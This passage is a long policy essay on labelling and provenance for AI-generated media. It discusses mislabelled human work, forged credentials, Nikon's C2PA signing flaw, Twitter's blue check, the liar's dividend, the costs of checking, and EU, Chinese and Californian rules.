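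Viewers who notice that unlabelled posts are hardly ever AI-generated may reasonably stop checking them. They are then more likely to believe a deliberate fake, though about as likely to see one as before. The implied truth effect was small in experiments, but it could grow if labels became reliable enough to justify trusting unlabelled posts.

More complete labelling of AI content would also leave most misinformation unlabelled. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found AI-generated pictures or video in 24% of misinformation posts on TikTok, 19% on YouTube and 7% on Facebook. Results from Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that labels start to prevent more false beliefs than they cause when roughly half of misinformation is AI-generated, and all three shares are well below that. This is a reason not to judge labelling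 by coverage alone.

### Labels on human work

Platforms sometimes label human work as AI-generated. When Meta introduced its "Made with AI" label in May 2024, it relied partly on metadata from other companies' software. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) reports that many Photoshop tools triggered the label even when AI had left 99% or more of the picture untouched. The metadata could be accurate, because the photographer had used an AI tool, but the label misdescribed a small edit as "Made with AI".

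Meta changed the wording to "AI info" that July. In September it announced another change, meant to show more clearly how much AI was used in a picture, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024).

Platforms now also use their own detection systems, which can wrongly label human work as AI-generated. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (August 2026) described this happening to people who pride themselves on not using AI. Some of them said the label felt like a "scarlet letter".

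Even a low error rate would produce many wrong labels, because most posts in the example above are made by people. If the platform with 33% coverage wrongly labelled 1% of those posts, 80 of its 740 labels (about 11%) would be wrong.

YouTube lets creators remove labels added by its detection system, but not labels based on C2PA metadata showing that AI generated the whole video. This seems sensible because the metadata is usually better evidence, but a deceptive creator who has removed the metadata can also remove any label the detection system adds.

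On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI posts that lack a label (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). The rule gives creators a reason to disclose AI use even if the label means fewer likes. But it works only when Instagram detects the AI, and the company admits that its systems "may not always get this right".

Facebook is making the same change. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta as saying that creators can regain their reach by either declaring that they used AI or requesting a review. If the system wrongly flags a photographer's real picture, the photographer may find it quicker to accept the AI label than to wait for a review. Later viewers would then see a false label that appeared to come from the photographer.

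## Forged and misleading credentials

Wrong labels on human work are mostly accidents, but people can also produce misleading signals on purpose. They can copy a mark, get a real signature for false content, or exploit an accurate record that a platform displays badly.

| Deception | What the viewer sees | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied icon or badge | A familiar mark that is only part of the picture | Nothing opens when she taps it |
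| Genuine signature on false content | A working icon and a valid record from a known company or camera | News that the signer's certificate is no longer trustworthy, or evidence from outside the file |
| Accurate record, misleading display | "AI-generated" on a photograph that AI barely touched | Details of what AI changed |

### Copied icons

A picture can include a drawing of the Content Credentials icon to make it look as if it has a signed record. Young and colleagues list this among the known attacks in their report for Microsoft. The real icon often appears over the picture itself, so a copy can sit where viewers expect it. Web pages couldn't fake a browser's padlock this way because it was in the address bar, where they couldn't draw. Tapping the copied icon would expose it, but only 4% of readers clicked on the C2PA label in the prototype news site experiment.

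They suggest countering copied icons by teaching people what the icon means and how to use it. For visible watermarks, they suggest having software compare the mark with the file's authenticated record, which is more promising. A platform could do the same with the icon and warn viewers when a picture shows it but has no manifest. Visible "AI-generated" marks need this protection too, because someone could add one to a real photograph to discredit it.

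### Sixty combinations, twenty good answers

Most of the Microsoft report concerns what checking software can safely tell people. The software it describes first looks for a manifest attached to the file, then for a watermark that leads to a copy of the manifest on a server. Lastly, it computes a fingerprint, a short code based on the picture's general appearance, and searches a database for pictures with matching fingerprints.

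Each check can have several results. For example, the watermark might be missing or lead to a manifest that doesn't match the file, or the server might not respond. The manifest check has three possible results and the other two checks have five each, which would make 75 combinations. Young and colleagues list 60 of these as possible and rate how much confidence each one justifies.

| Manifest attached to the file | Combinations | High confidence | Low or lowest confidence | No conclusion |
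|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present and matches | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Present but doesn't match | 22 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Missing | 22 | 2 | 14 | 6 |

Sixteen of the 20 high-confidence combinations have an intact manifest. In the other four, the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. A hash matches only an exact copy, so the remaining combinations don't qualify as high-confidence. A watermark can survive editing, so finding one doesn't show whether someone has since changed the picture. Fingerprints are even weaker evidence, because two different pictures can share one, and a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint.

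The figure of 20 in 60 counts possible situations, some far more common than others, so it isn't a success rate. According to the report, checks on most files will probably be inconclusive until C2PA is more widespread. Ordinary compression by a social media platform also breaks the match with the original hash, unless the platform signs a new record for its own copy.

"High confidence" means only that the file and the signer's statements about it are unchanged. The statements could have been false from the start. The 60 combinations apply when a company generates and signs the file on its own secure servers, where it can vouch for what the software did. On an ordinary computer, the owner can alter the program that writes the record. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline cameras can't provide high confidence either, and that trustworthy signing needs protected hardware inside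 the device.

### Reversal attacks

In the report, a "reversal attack" is a deception that uses provenance signals to make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic.

In one example, somebody uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph, and the tool correctly records that AI modified part of the picture. If a platform then reads only the watermark and displays "AI-generated", viewers may dismiss a photograph that is accurate in every way that matters, even though nobody has forged anything. A better display would show a thumbnail of the original and mark the changed area, so that viewers who opened it could see how little AI had done.

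A wrong label could have a sizeable effect. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment, wrongly warning people that a real video was a deepfake reduced the video's influence on how guilty they thought the official was by about 36%. A small label would probably have less effect.

In the opposite attack, someone gives a synthetic picture a record naming a camera as its source and signs the record with a stolen but genuine certificate. Checking software can reject the picture only if someone has discovered and reported the theft and the software's list of trusted signers is up to date. Until then, a viewer who opens the record will find a valid signature and the name of a camera, and she may be more convinced that the picture is real than someone who never looked. Valid padlocks on phishing sites and Carroll's certificate for the wrong Stripe misled people in the same way, because the cryptography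 worked but people drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Older kinds of metadata have no signature, so anyone can edit them. Changing the date could make a photograph of today's protest look years old. From January 2027, a California law will require large platforms to show certain provenance data in widely adopted formats. Young and colleagues warn that the law could lead platforms to display manipulated, unsigned metadata.

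### Showing only the best results

Their main advice about what to display is that public checking tools should consider showing only high-confidence results. Weaker results would go to forensic investigators, who know how they can mislead. If a tool does show weaker results to the public, it should clearly distinguish them from the high-confidence ones.

This would prevent some of the confusion, but it would also hide useful evidence. Suppose an AI-generated picture has lost its manifest and a platform has compressed it, but its watermark is still readable. The watermark can't show that the file is an exact copy, so the report rates the result as low confidence. But most people who check a picture want to know whether AI was involved, and the watermark is strong evidence that it was. I think a tool should report the watermark, with a note that it doesn't show how much of the picture AI changed.

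The greater harm is to authentic footage without credentials. A tool that follows the advice shows nothing for either a witness's real video or an unmarked fake. Young and colleagues expect people to grow more suspicious of content without credentials as credentials become common. They suggest that tools might then need to say that provenance "cannot be asserted", and they mention people who film human rights abuses without access to provenance tools. But that wording could further reduce trust in real footage, because some viewers might read it as an accusation. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, incomplete records lowered trust in honest media.

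In The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at Berkeley, says he expects that industry-wide adoption of the plan would make it "significantly harder" to deceive the public, though not impossible for skilled attackers. The article also reports that Microsoft did not commit to following the recommendations in its own products.

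### The pug that Nikon's camera signed

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs with Content Credentials. Nikon (2025) said the service behind it "increases the credibility of images". About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack found that he could make the Z6 III sign a picture from a camera without the feature. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the signed picture passed authentication checks.

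Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Over the following weeks, Horshack got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

The suspension only stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), a camera that already had one could keep signing pictures until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, which removed the certificate. About two weeks after confirming the fault, Nikon emailed registered users to say that it was invalidating every certificate issued since the launch and that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

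Revoking a certificate doesn't change the files already signed with it, so checking software has to look up whether the certificate is still good. The available tools didn't do this by default. Horshack's false pictures failed when he made the tools check for revocation, but otherwise still passed. heise online's *Photo news* also reported that other checking sites were still accepting them. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers of one widely available tool to make it check for revoked certificates automatically.

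An ordinary viewer had almost no chance of knowing that the credential was misleading. The image of a pug in a cockpit was obviously not a photograph, but a believable fake would have carried the same valid record from a Nikon camera, and every further panel would have supported it. To discover the problem, the viewer would have had to follow photography news or own the camera, and then change a checking tool's default setting.

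The revocation also affected honest photographers. It covered every certificate from the period, so a tool that checked for revocation would reject their real photographs along with the pug image. PetaPixel mentions no case of anyone using the fault to deceive the public, and the service was only days old when Horshack found it. If he had found it after two years, Nikon would have had to choose between leaving forgeries valid and discrediting two years of genuine news pictures.

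### The blue check

Twitter's blue check was a trusted mark whose meaning the company later changed. Twitter introduced the badge in 2009, after deciding that removing impostor accounts wasn't enough. The badge certified who controlled an account, not whether its posts were true. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Account Verification on Social Media* that an account had to be "active", "notable" and "authentic" to qualify, and that its owner had to provide proof of identity, such as a photo of a driver's license.

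In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter began selling the same badge for $8 a month. A buyer needed a confirmed phone number and an account more than 90 days old. The rules still prohibited impersonation, but Twitter no longer asked for proof of identity.

Impostors quickly bought badges. One fake account in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly announced that "insulin is now free", and patients and healthcare providers reacted with hope and confusion. Twitter took about eight hours to remove the account. By then, Eli Lilly's market value had fallen by billions of dollars, although Xiao and colleagues caution that the cause is hard to establish. The badge on the fake account was real, so inspecting it wouldn't have revealed the impostor.

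In January 2023, Xiao and colleagues surveyed 299 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and race. More than half thought the blue check still required proof of identity. Over 80% misunderstood the new gold and gray checks, which were for organizations and governments. Older people and those with less digital experience may have been slightly more likely to misunderstand the blue check.

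The survey took place only about two months after the change, and some people have probably learned the new rules since. At the time, accounts that Twitter had verified under the old rules still had the same blue check, so even someone who knew about the change couldn't tell from the badge alone whether anyone had checked the owner's identity.

Two studies from 2019, which Xiao and colleagues summarise, found that the badge didn't make people consider a tweet more credible. But the badge can still help an impostor pass as someone else. Readers believed the insulin announcement because they thought it came from Eli Lilly, and the badge supported that belief. Xiao and colleagues also tracked 2.85 million accounts before and after the change and found that those promoting cryptocurrencies were disproportionately likely to gain a badge. They take this as a sign that people were exploiting the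 confusion, though honest enthusiasts might have bought badges too.

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million under the Digital Services Act for its verification badge, poor access to advertising records, and poor access to data for researchers. According to EU Reporter's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission found that the badge deceived users because anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they were. *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a summary by the Polish regulator UKE, adds that the law doesn't require platforms to verify users. X could have sold the same badge legally if it hadn't presented it as verification.

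X has appealed. It has also changed its description of badge holders from "verified" to "premium", according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). However, the badge still looks the way it did when it certified identity (Samyn and Rossetti, *Renting credibility*, 2026, for the European consumer organisation BEUC), so the change helps only people who read the new description.

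They see a greater danger in how X's algorithm treats accounts with a badge. The badge could change which posts people see even if they pay no attention to it. After the killing of three children in Southport, England, in 2024, false claims about the killer's identity went viral when accounts with the badge repeated them, according to evidence to the UK Parliament cited in Media@LSE's *How verified accounts on X fuelled far right riots in the UK* (2025).

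### Dismissing real footage as fake

Convincing fakes make it easier for people to deny real evidence, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was made with AI. Thousands of people had been there, and news organizations had their own pictures and video.

A provenance signal can make a claim like Trump's look like a technical finding, though his didn't depend on one. Young and colleagues warn that people already use the results of AI checks to dismiss authentic content. Their example is Iran. Mahsa Alimardani described the problem there in The Atlantic in January 2026, arguing that both AI manipulation and the suspicion of it help those with the most to hide.

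A faulty tool can give a false result, as when Gemini reported a watermark in a real photograph, but a correct result can also mislead people. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone makes an AI picture that closely resembles a real photograph. A detector correctly identifies the imitation as synthetic, and the attacker presents that finding as evidence that the original is fake.

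According to the report, a digital signature on the original file is the only trustworthy protection against false claims that it is fake. A news agency with suitable cameras can provide one, but a protester with an old phone and no internet connection probably can't. The report acknowledges that secure online signing is neither feasible nor desirable in many dangerous situations. As signatures become normal for professional photographs, a government may find it easier to dismiss the protester's video because it is unsigned.

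### Can a forgeable mark be worse than no mark?

It can, if people trust the mark much more than it deserves. As an invented example, suppose 800 genuine and 200 fake news pictures are circulating. Without a mark, people believe 80% of the genuine pictures and half of the fakes. Now 400 of the genuine pictures get a mark, and forgers obtain it for some of the fakes. People believe every marked picture and judge the rest as before.

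| | Genuine pictures believed | Fakes believed |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | 640 | 100 |
| Mark, on 10 fakes | 720 | 105 |
| Mark, on 100 fakes | 720 | 150 |

With ten forgeries, people believe 80 more genuine pictures and five more fakes. The mark does more harm than good only if believing a fake is over 16 times (80 / 5) as harmful as doubting a genuine picture. With 100 forgeries, that threshold falls to 1.6.

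The average harm from a fake may be misleading, because forging a mark takes effort and forgers would save it for the fakes that matter most to them, such as a made-up attack during a war. A few of those could outweigh many small benefits. Young and colleagues describe a similar paradox with AI detectors, where the mistakes of the best detectors may do the most damage because people trust those detectors most.

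People could reduce the harm by being slightly more careful with unmarked pictures. In the example with ten forgeries, they would believe fewer fakes than before if they accepted 47% of unmarked pictures instead of 50%. But research on padlocks and security pictures suggests that most people don't react when a mark is missing. Extra suspicion would also lead people to reject more of the 400 genuine pictures without a mark.

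The example assumes that people's trust stays the same as forgeries spread, but it may change slowly. Many Chrome users kept trusting the padlock after most phishing sites had one, and most people in the 2023 survey still thought the blue check had the meaning Twitter had abandoned. A badge that anyone could buy was probably worse than no badge for a reader trying to tell a company from an impostor.

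## Who should do the checking

To avoid every deceptive video, a viewer would have to look for labels, open credentials, run files through detectors and remember that any of these can be wrong. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people are often right to refuse this kind of work. He was writing about passwords, web addresses and certificate warnings, but his argument applies to any advice that everyone should guard against a rare harm. Browser makers have since moved much of the checking from the user to the software.

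### Herley's calculation

Attacks hurt a few people, while security advice takes up everyone's time every day. Suppose that following some advice for a year lowers a person's chance of suffering a harm of size H by Δp. By Herley's test, the advice is worth following only if the year's effort is a smaller burden to her than Δp × H, the expected harm it prevents. He thought security experts usually asked only whether Δp was above zero.

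For phishing, he used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim each year and assumed that each victim lost ten hours recovering. That averages 2.22 minutes a year across all users. Reading web addresses carefully for a minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year. Even if this stopped every attack, it would take 164 times as much time as it saved.

Counting the stolen money didn't change the result much. Herley put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each adult online, and banks appeared to refund almost all of the money. Federal rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if she reported it within two days.

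Herley didn't think all security advice was bad, and he wrote that the paper should not encourage anyone to ignore it. He wanted experts to retire outdated advice, rank the rest by importance and aim it at the people most at risk.

His averages have weaknesses. The 0.37% comes from a population in which some people were already careful, so it might rise if everyone stopped being careful. A rare attack can also ruin someone's life. Herley knew of no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone from harm, but he was writing before the alleged attack on Facebook users in Syria, in which heeding a warning could have mattered a great deal. Still, the gap is 164-fold, so his conclusion would hold even if the averages were well off.

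### The same calculation for labels

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of people lose $500 and ten hours to a deceptive AI video each year. If an hour is worth $15, each victim loses the equivalent of $650. Suppose also that any of the habits below would halve the risk. Each habit is then worth $3.25 a year to the average person (0.01 × 0.5 × $650), or 13 minutes of their time.

| Habit | Checks a year | Time per check | Cost a year | Benefit a year |
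|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a label on each of 200 posts a day | 73,000 | half a second | $152 | $3.25 |
| Run one suspicious post a week through a detector | 52 | 90 seconds | $19.50 | $3.25 |
| Call back before paying after an unexpected request | 4 | 2 minutes | $2 | $3.25 |

Looking for labels costs about 47 times as much as it saves. It would be worthwhile only if nearly half of all people fell victim every year. Only calling back saves more than it costs, because people seldom need to do it and money is always at stake when they do. The table probably overstates the value of labels and detectors, since many fakes carry no mark for either to show.

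The calculation leaves out harm to other people. Someone who believes a fake video of a riot may lose nothing herself, but she may pass it to people who act on it. Checking could then be worthwhile for society and still be a waste of time for each viewer.

One reason to have somebody check each video once, on everyone's behalf, is the time it would save. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, the median deepfake with a known view count had 160,000 views. If every viewer spent 90 seconds running that video through a detector, they would spend 4,000 hours in total. A platform could run the same check once, at upload.

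### What browsers do without asking

In 2009, Herley listed six ways for a customer to reach PayPal's website. She was protected from the start only if she typed the full address, including "https://", or opened a bookmark that contained it. The other four ways began with an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could send her to a fake site.

Browsers and websites have since closed most of that gap. A standard called HSTS, published in 2012, lets a site tell browsers to connect to it only over HTTPS. Browsers also come with a list of sites that have asked for this, which protects people on their first visit. If such a site's certificate is faulty, the browser refuses to connect and doesn't let the user bypass the warning.

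Encryption also became cheaper for site owners after Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, opened to the public in 2015. It gives away certificates that software can install and renew automatically. Chrome's "not secure" notices gave owners another reason to adopt encryption. Someone who types "paypal.com" today gets protection that only very careful people had in 2009, without needing to know what HTTPS is.

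Full-page warnings for phishing and malware sites rely on blocklists such as Google's, so finding a site once can protect everyone who uses the list. But the list can't protect anyone from a new phishing page until somebody finds it.

Passkeys can protect even a customer who is completely fooled. A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. Her phone or computer gives the public key to the bank and stores the private key with the bank's domain name. At login, the bank sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with the private key only if the browser is on that domain.

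Nearly everyone in the 2006 study fell for the fake Bank of the West site at bankofthevvest.com. If they had used passkeys, the browser would have found no key for that address and had nothing to send. Attackers can still target a password or a recovery email if the bank accepts those as alternatives.

A passkey doesn't help a customer who logs in to her real bank and sends money to a criminal because a video persuaded her. The software can confirm that she has reached the right bank, but not that she has a good reason to pay.

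### Informed viewers

The first argument for leaving the decision to viewers is that it respects their autonomy. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) argue that knowing where content came from will help people "take informed decisions" while preserving freedom of expression. A label leaves the post up and lets each person decide what to make of it. Viewers also know things that platforms don't, such as whether a brother would really ask for money in a video message.

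The best evidence comes from experiments that made sure people received the information. A specific warning removed much of the deepfake's influence in the bribery experiment, and provenance records helped people recognise composite pictures. But people scrolling a feed usually don't give this information the attention that the experiments ensured, and phishing training produced small gains at best.

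More labels could also make each one less useful. PPC Land quotes Meta's warning that a growing number of labels and disclosures could end up "overwhelming people". Meta has a commercial interest in fewer rules, but research on habituation supports the concern.

### Platforms that read the signals

*Drowning in AI Slop* argues that labelling by platforms likely remains essential, because people can easily remove machine-readable marks and EU law doesn't require private individuals to label the deepfakes they post.

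Platforms can also do more than label content. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* breaks down 153 million moderation decisions about synthetic media in the EU's database. Platforms removed content in about 130 million cases and demoted it in 19 million. They acted on their own initiative in 98% of cases, so very few decisions depended on someone complaining. Platforms can therefore act on a scale that viewers can't match, but the figures don't show whether the decisions were right or whether platforms acted because the content was synthetic.

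The main objection is that mistakes become harder to see as platforms do more, because viewers can't dispute the removal of a video they never saw the way they can dispute a wrong label. The same paper cites a study of TikTok's COVID-19 warnings in which 37.3% of the videos examined contained benign information but carried a warning, while 7.7% contained harmful or misleading information and had no warning. Those warnings weren't about AI, but a similar error could hide a witness's genuine footage.

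These errors may also affect some languages and groups more than others. The paper recommends telling people which part of their content the system flagged as synthetic and letting them submit evidence in an appeal. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, already requires platforms to give users reasons for moderation decisions. This helps uploaders who have time to appeal, but news footage may lose most of its value before an appeal succeeds.

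Automatic checking would also give a few companies great influence over what passes as real. Their incentives aren't neutral, since AI labels can reduce the engagement that platforms depend on.

### AI companies that mark their output

Marking AI-generated content at the source has a technical advantage. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) explain in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that without a watermark, detectors must look for a model's imperfections, which its developers are trying to eliminate. With a watermark, the AI company adds a signal for the detector to find, and the designers can often calculate how frequently unmarked content would trigger the detector by chance.

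Many large companies now support marking, and most of the files in the September 2026 upload test carried a machine-readable mark when they left the AI tool.

Somebody who wants to deceive people needs only one tool that adds no mark. Some companies may opt out, and people can run AI models on their own computers and leave out the watermarking step. If all the big companies marked their output, that would still catch careless deception, including by people who don't know the mark is there, but it would do much less against organised fraud.

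Susser and colleagues think watermarks are better suited to measuring how much AI content a platform carries, much as health officials test wastewater to track a disease without testing each person. Suppose a detector catches 90% of watermarked uploads, wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, and flags 19% of all uploads. The watermarked share is then (0.19 − 0.001) / (0.90 − 0.001), or about 21%. This is a minimum for all AI content, because it leaves out content from tools that add no watermark. The estimate wouldn't identify any particular fake, but a regulator could use it to see whether the share was rising, and viewers wouldn't have to check anything.

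Marking AI output also poses less risk to privacy than asking everyone to sign real footage. A watermark can identify the AI tool without identifying its user. A signed video of police violence may record the time, place and device, which could help the police find the person who filmed it. The person filming can leave those details out, but the record then provides less evidence about the video, and a platform that favoured detailed records would put pressure on them to include the details.

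The European Commission's guidelines avoid part of this problem. They don't require AI companies to keep a full history of a file, and they place no duty on someone who only films an event. But if a witness used an AI tool to hide bystanders' faces, the tool might mark the video, and a platform might then label it as AI-generated.

### Newsrooms and banks

An institution can also check content for other people and take responsibility for the result. The AI Act relies on this for text about matters of public interest. A publisher must normally disclose that AI wrote such text, but not if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

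For this exemption to apply, the European Commission requires the review to include fact-checking, not just spelling corrections. If an AI tool makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher should also make the responsible person or organisation easy to identify and contact. The exemption doesn't cover deepfakes, which need a label even in a newspaper.

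Journalists can check things that a signature can't show, such as whether the weather in a video matches the weather that day. In the six-outlet experiment, which used only authentic pictures, the panel describing such checks raised trust the most. The main objection is that newsrooms can check only a small share of what people see. Their verdict also does little to persuade someone who distrusts them.

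Banks are better placed to prevent financial harm because they can stop a payment. How hard they try depends partly on who bears the loss. The American $50 limit covers transfers the customer didn't authorise, but generally not those she was tricked into making. Since October 2024, British rules have required banks to refund most people tricked in this way, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to look for warning signs.

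The drawback is that banks delay some honest payments and ask intrusive questions. Criminals also coach their victims to lie to the bank, so even a good question may not stop a payment.

### How the law divides the duty

| Law | AI company | Person who posts | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mark output and make detection available | Label deepfakes, if acting professionally | No duty for merely hosting content |
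| EU Digital Services Act | None | None | If very large, reduce systemic risks, possibly with labels |
| China's labelling measures | Add visible labels and hidden metadata | Declare AI content | Check metadata and label posts |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Add hidden marks and offer a free detector | None | From January 2027, detect and show provenance data |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that companies had until 2 December to start marking the output of systems that were already on the market. Content made before August doesn't need marks or labels.

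The law requires that people be able to see a deepfake label without any special tool, and a label buried under layers of menus doesn't count. But for a hidden mark, the European Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when a person decides to check the content and opens a detector. An AI company can therefore comply even if hardly anyone ever checks.

The duties also leave gaps. A private person who posts a deepfake for fun doesn't have to label it, though a creator who regularly earns money from posts does. Open-source AI systems must mark their output, but the duty doesn't cover a bare model that isn't yet a complete system. If somebody downloads such a model, runs it at home and posts the result for fun, it may be hard to find anyone with a practical duty to mark or label it. The platform hosting the post has no duty under the AI Act either, although the Commission strongly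 encourages platforms to preserve existing marks.

The Commission's July 2026 guidelines are not binding. A voluntary code of practice, published that June, gives companies a more detailed way to comply. Under the code, AI companies should generally use several layers of marking, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* describes a March draft that combined signed metadata with an invisible watermark. The draft also had separate icons for content that AI had generated and content it had only modified. This could help photographers whose retouched pictures now get the same label as fully generated ones.

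CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among those that signed the section for AI companies. Companies that didn't sign must show that their own methods satisfy the law, and they can expect more questions from regulators.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. National authorities do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office is responsible mainly where one company supplies both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, or where the system is part of a very large platform or search engine.

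Poland's AI office, which began work on 28 October 2026, is the first fully established national enforcer, according to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The article also reports that common EU standards for marking and detection were unfinished when the grace period ended. On 5 December, the marking duty for older systems was only three days old, so a lack of fines would be weak evidence of how strictly regulators will enforce it.

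The DSA covers what platforms do with content after somebody posts it. Article 35 requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public security. It lists prominent markings on deceptive synthetic media as one possible measure, but a platform may choose others. Unlike the AI Act, the article covers fakes made with any technique, including ordinary editing software. Guidelines on elections also recommend that labels stay attached when users share a post on the same platform.

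China gives platforms a more direct role. Gao and colleagues found that, as of their 2025 study, it was the only country with nationwide rules requiring labels on all kinds of AI content shared publicly online. Under these rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, platforms must check posts for hidden metadata and label a post as AI-generated if they find it. If there is no metadata but the uploader says that AI was involved, the platform labels the post as possibly AI-generated. If neither is present but the platform detects other traces of AI, it labels the post as suspected AI content.

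This grading shows viewers how strong the evidence is, which most platforms' labels elsewhere don't. It also lets a platform publicly mark an authentic video as suspect on the basis of a guess. The measures prohibit maliciously removing or forging labels, but such a ban mostly deters people who expect to be caught.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after a seven-month delay. It covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden marks in pictures, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and offer a free detector that doesn't reveal personal information from a file's record. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Several of the companies that Indicator and WITNESS examined that August had no apparent public detector.

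From January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect and show provenance data, and will bar websites that distribute AI systems from knowingly offering ones that don't add the required marks. The rule for these websites is a rare attempt to deal with unmarked tools when people download them, although it can't affect copies already on people's computers or websites outside California's control. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users add provenance data to what they record.

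### Where the browser model breaks down

A browser can block a phishing page because the page has no legitimate use. Most AI-generated content is lawful and harmless, so a mark identifying content as AI-generated is not by itself a reason to block it.

Suppose a platform has 200,000 AI-generated videos, 400 of which promote frauds (these figures are invented). Blocking every AI video would remove the 400 frauds along with 199,600 harmless videos, or 499 for each fraud. Now suppose 1,000 of the AI videos show a famous person recommending an investment, including 300 of the frauds. Holding only those 1,000 for review would catch three quarters of the AI frauds and delay 700 other videos, or about two for each fraud. Most of the improvement comes from knowing what the videos ask people to do. A mark would help only if the fraudsters had left it in place.

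Payment checks can work without any mark on the content. Many British banks compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account, and banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. If the names don't match, the customer gets a warning before the money leaves. The check works the same way whether the criminal used a deepfake, a real photograph or a convincing voice. It fails if the criminal has told the victim to expect a warning, or has opened an account in a suitable name, as Carroll did when he registered his own "Stripe, Inc".

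Platforms can also look for impersonation directly. In October 2024, Meta announced a test that compared faces in suspected scam advertisements with celebrities' profile pictures. If the faces matched and Meta confirmed the scam, it blocked the advertisement. In 2025, YouTube began offering some creators a tool that finds videos in which AI may have copied their faces. Such checks suit fraud better than AI labels do, because the harm comes from using someone's identity to deceive people. But they require companies to analyse faces, and most private individuals have no such protection. A person also has to decide whether a match is fraud, parody or an ordinary news report.

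Ranking is a milder use of provenance signals. Gao and colleagues found that some platforms limited how people could earn money from AI content or helped users control how much of it they saw. TikTok announced such a control in November 2025. A viewer who dislikes AI videos can set it once instead of judging a label on every post. Mistakes in ranking also do less damage, since a missed label only lets one unwanted video into her feed.

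The same signals would be more dangerous if a platform demoted everything without credentials, because that would bury recordings by people whose phones don't sign files and by witnesses who had removed the provenance details for their own safety. A platform can reasonably take a detected AI mark into account when recommending videos to someone who has asked for less AI content, but a missing credential is too weak as evidence to justify hiding a video.
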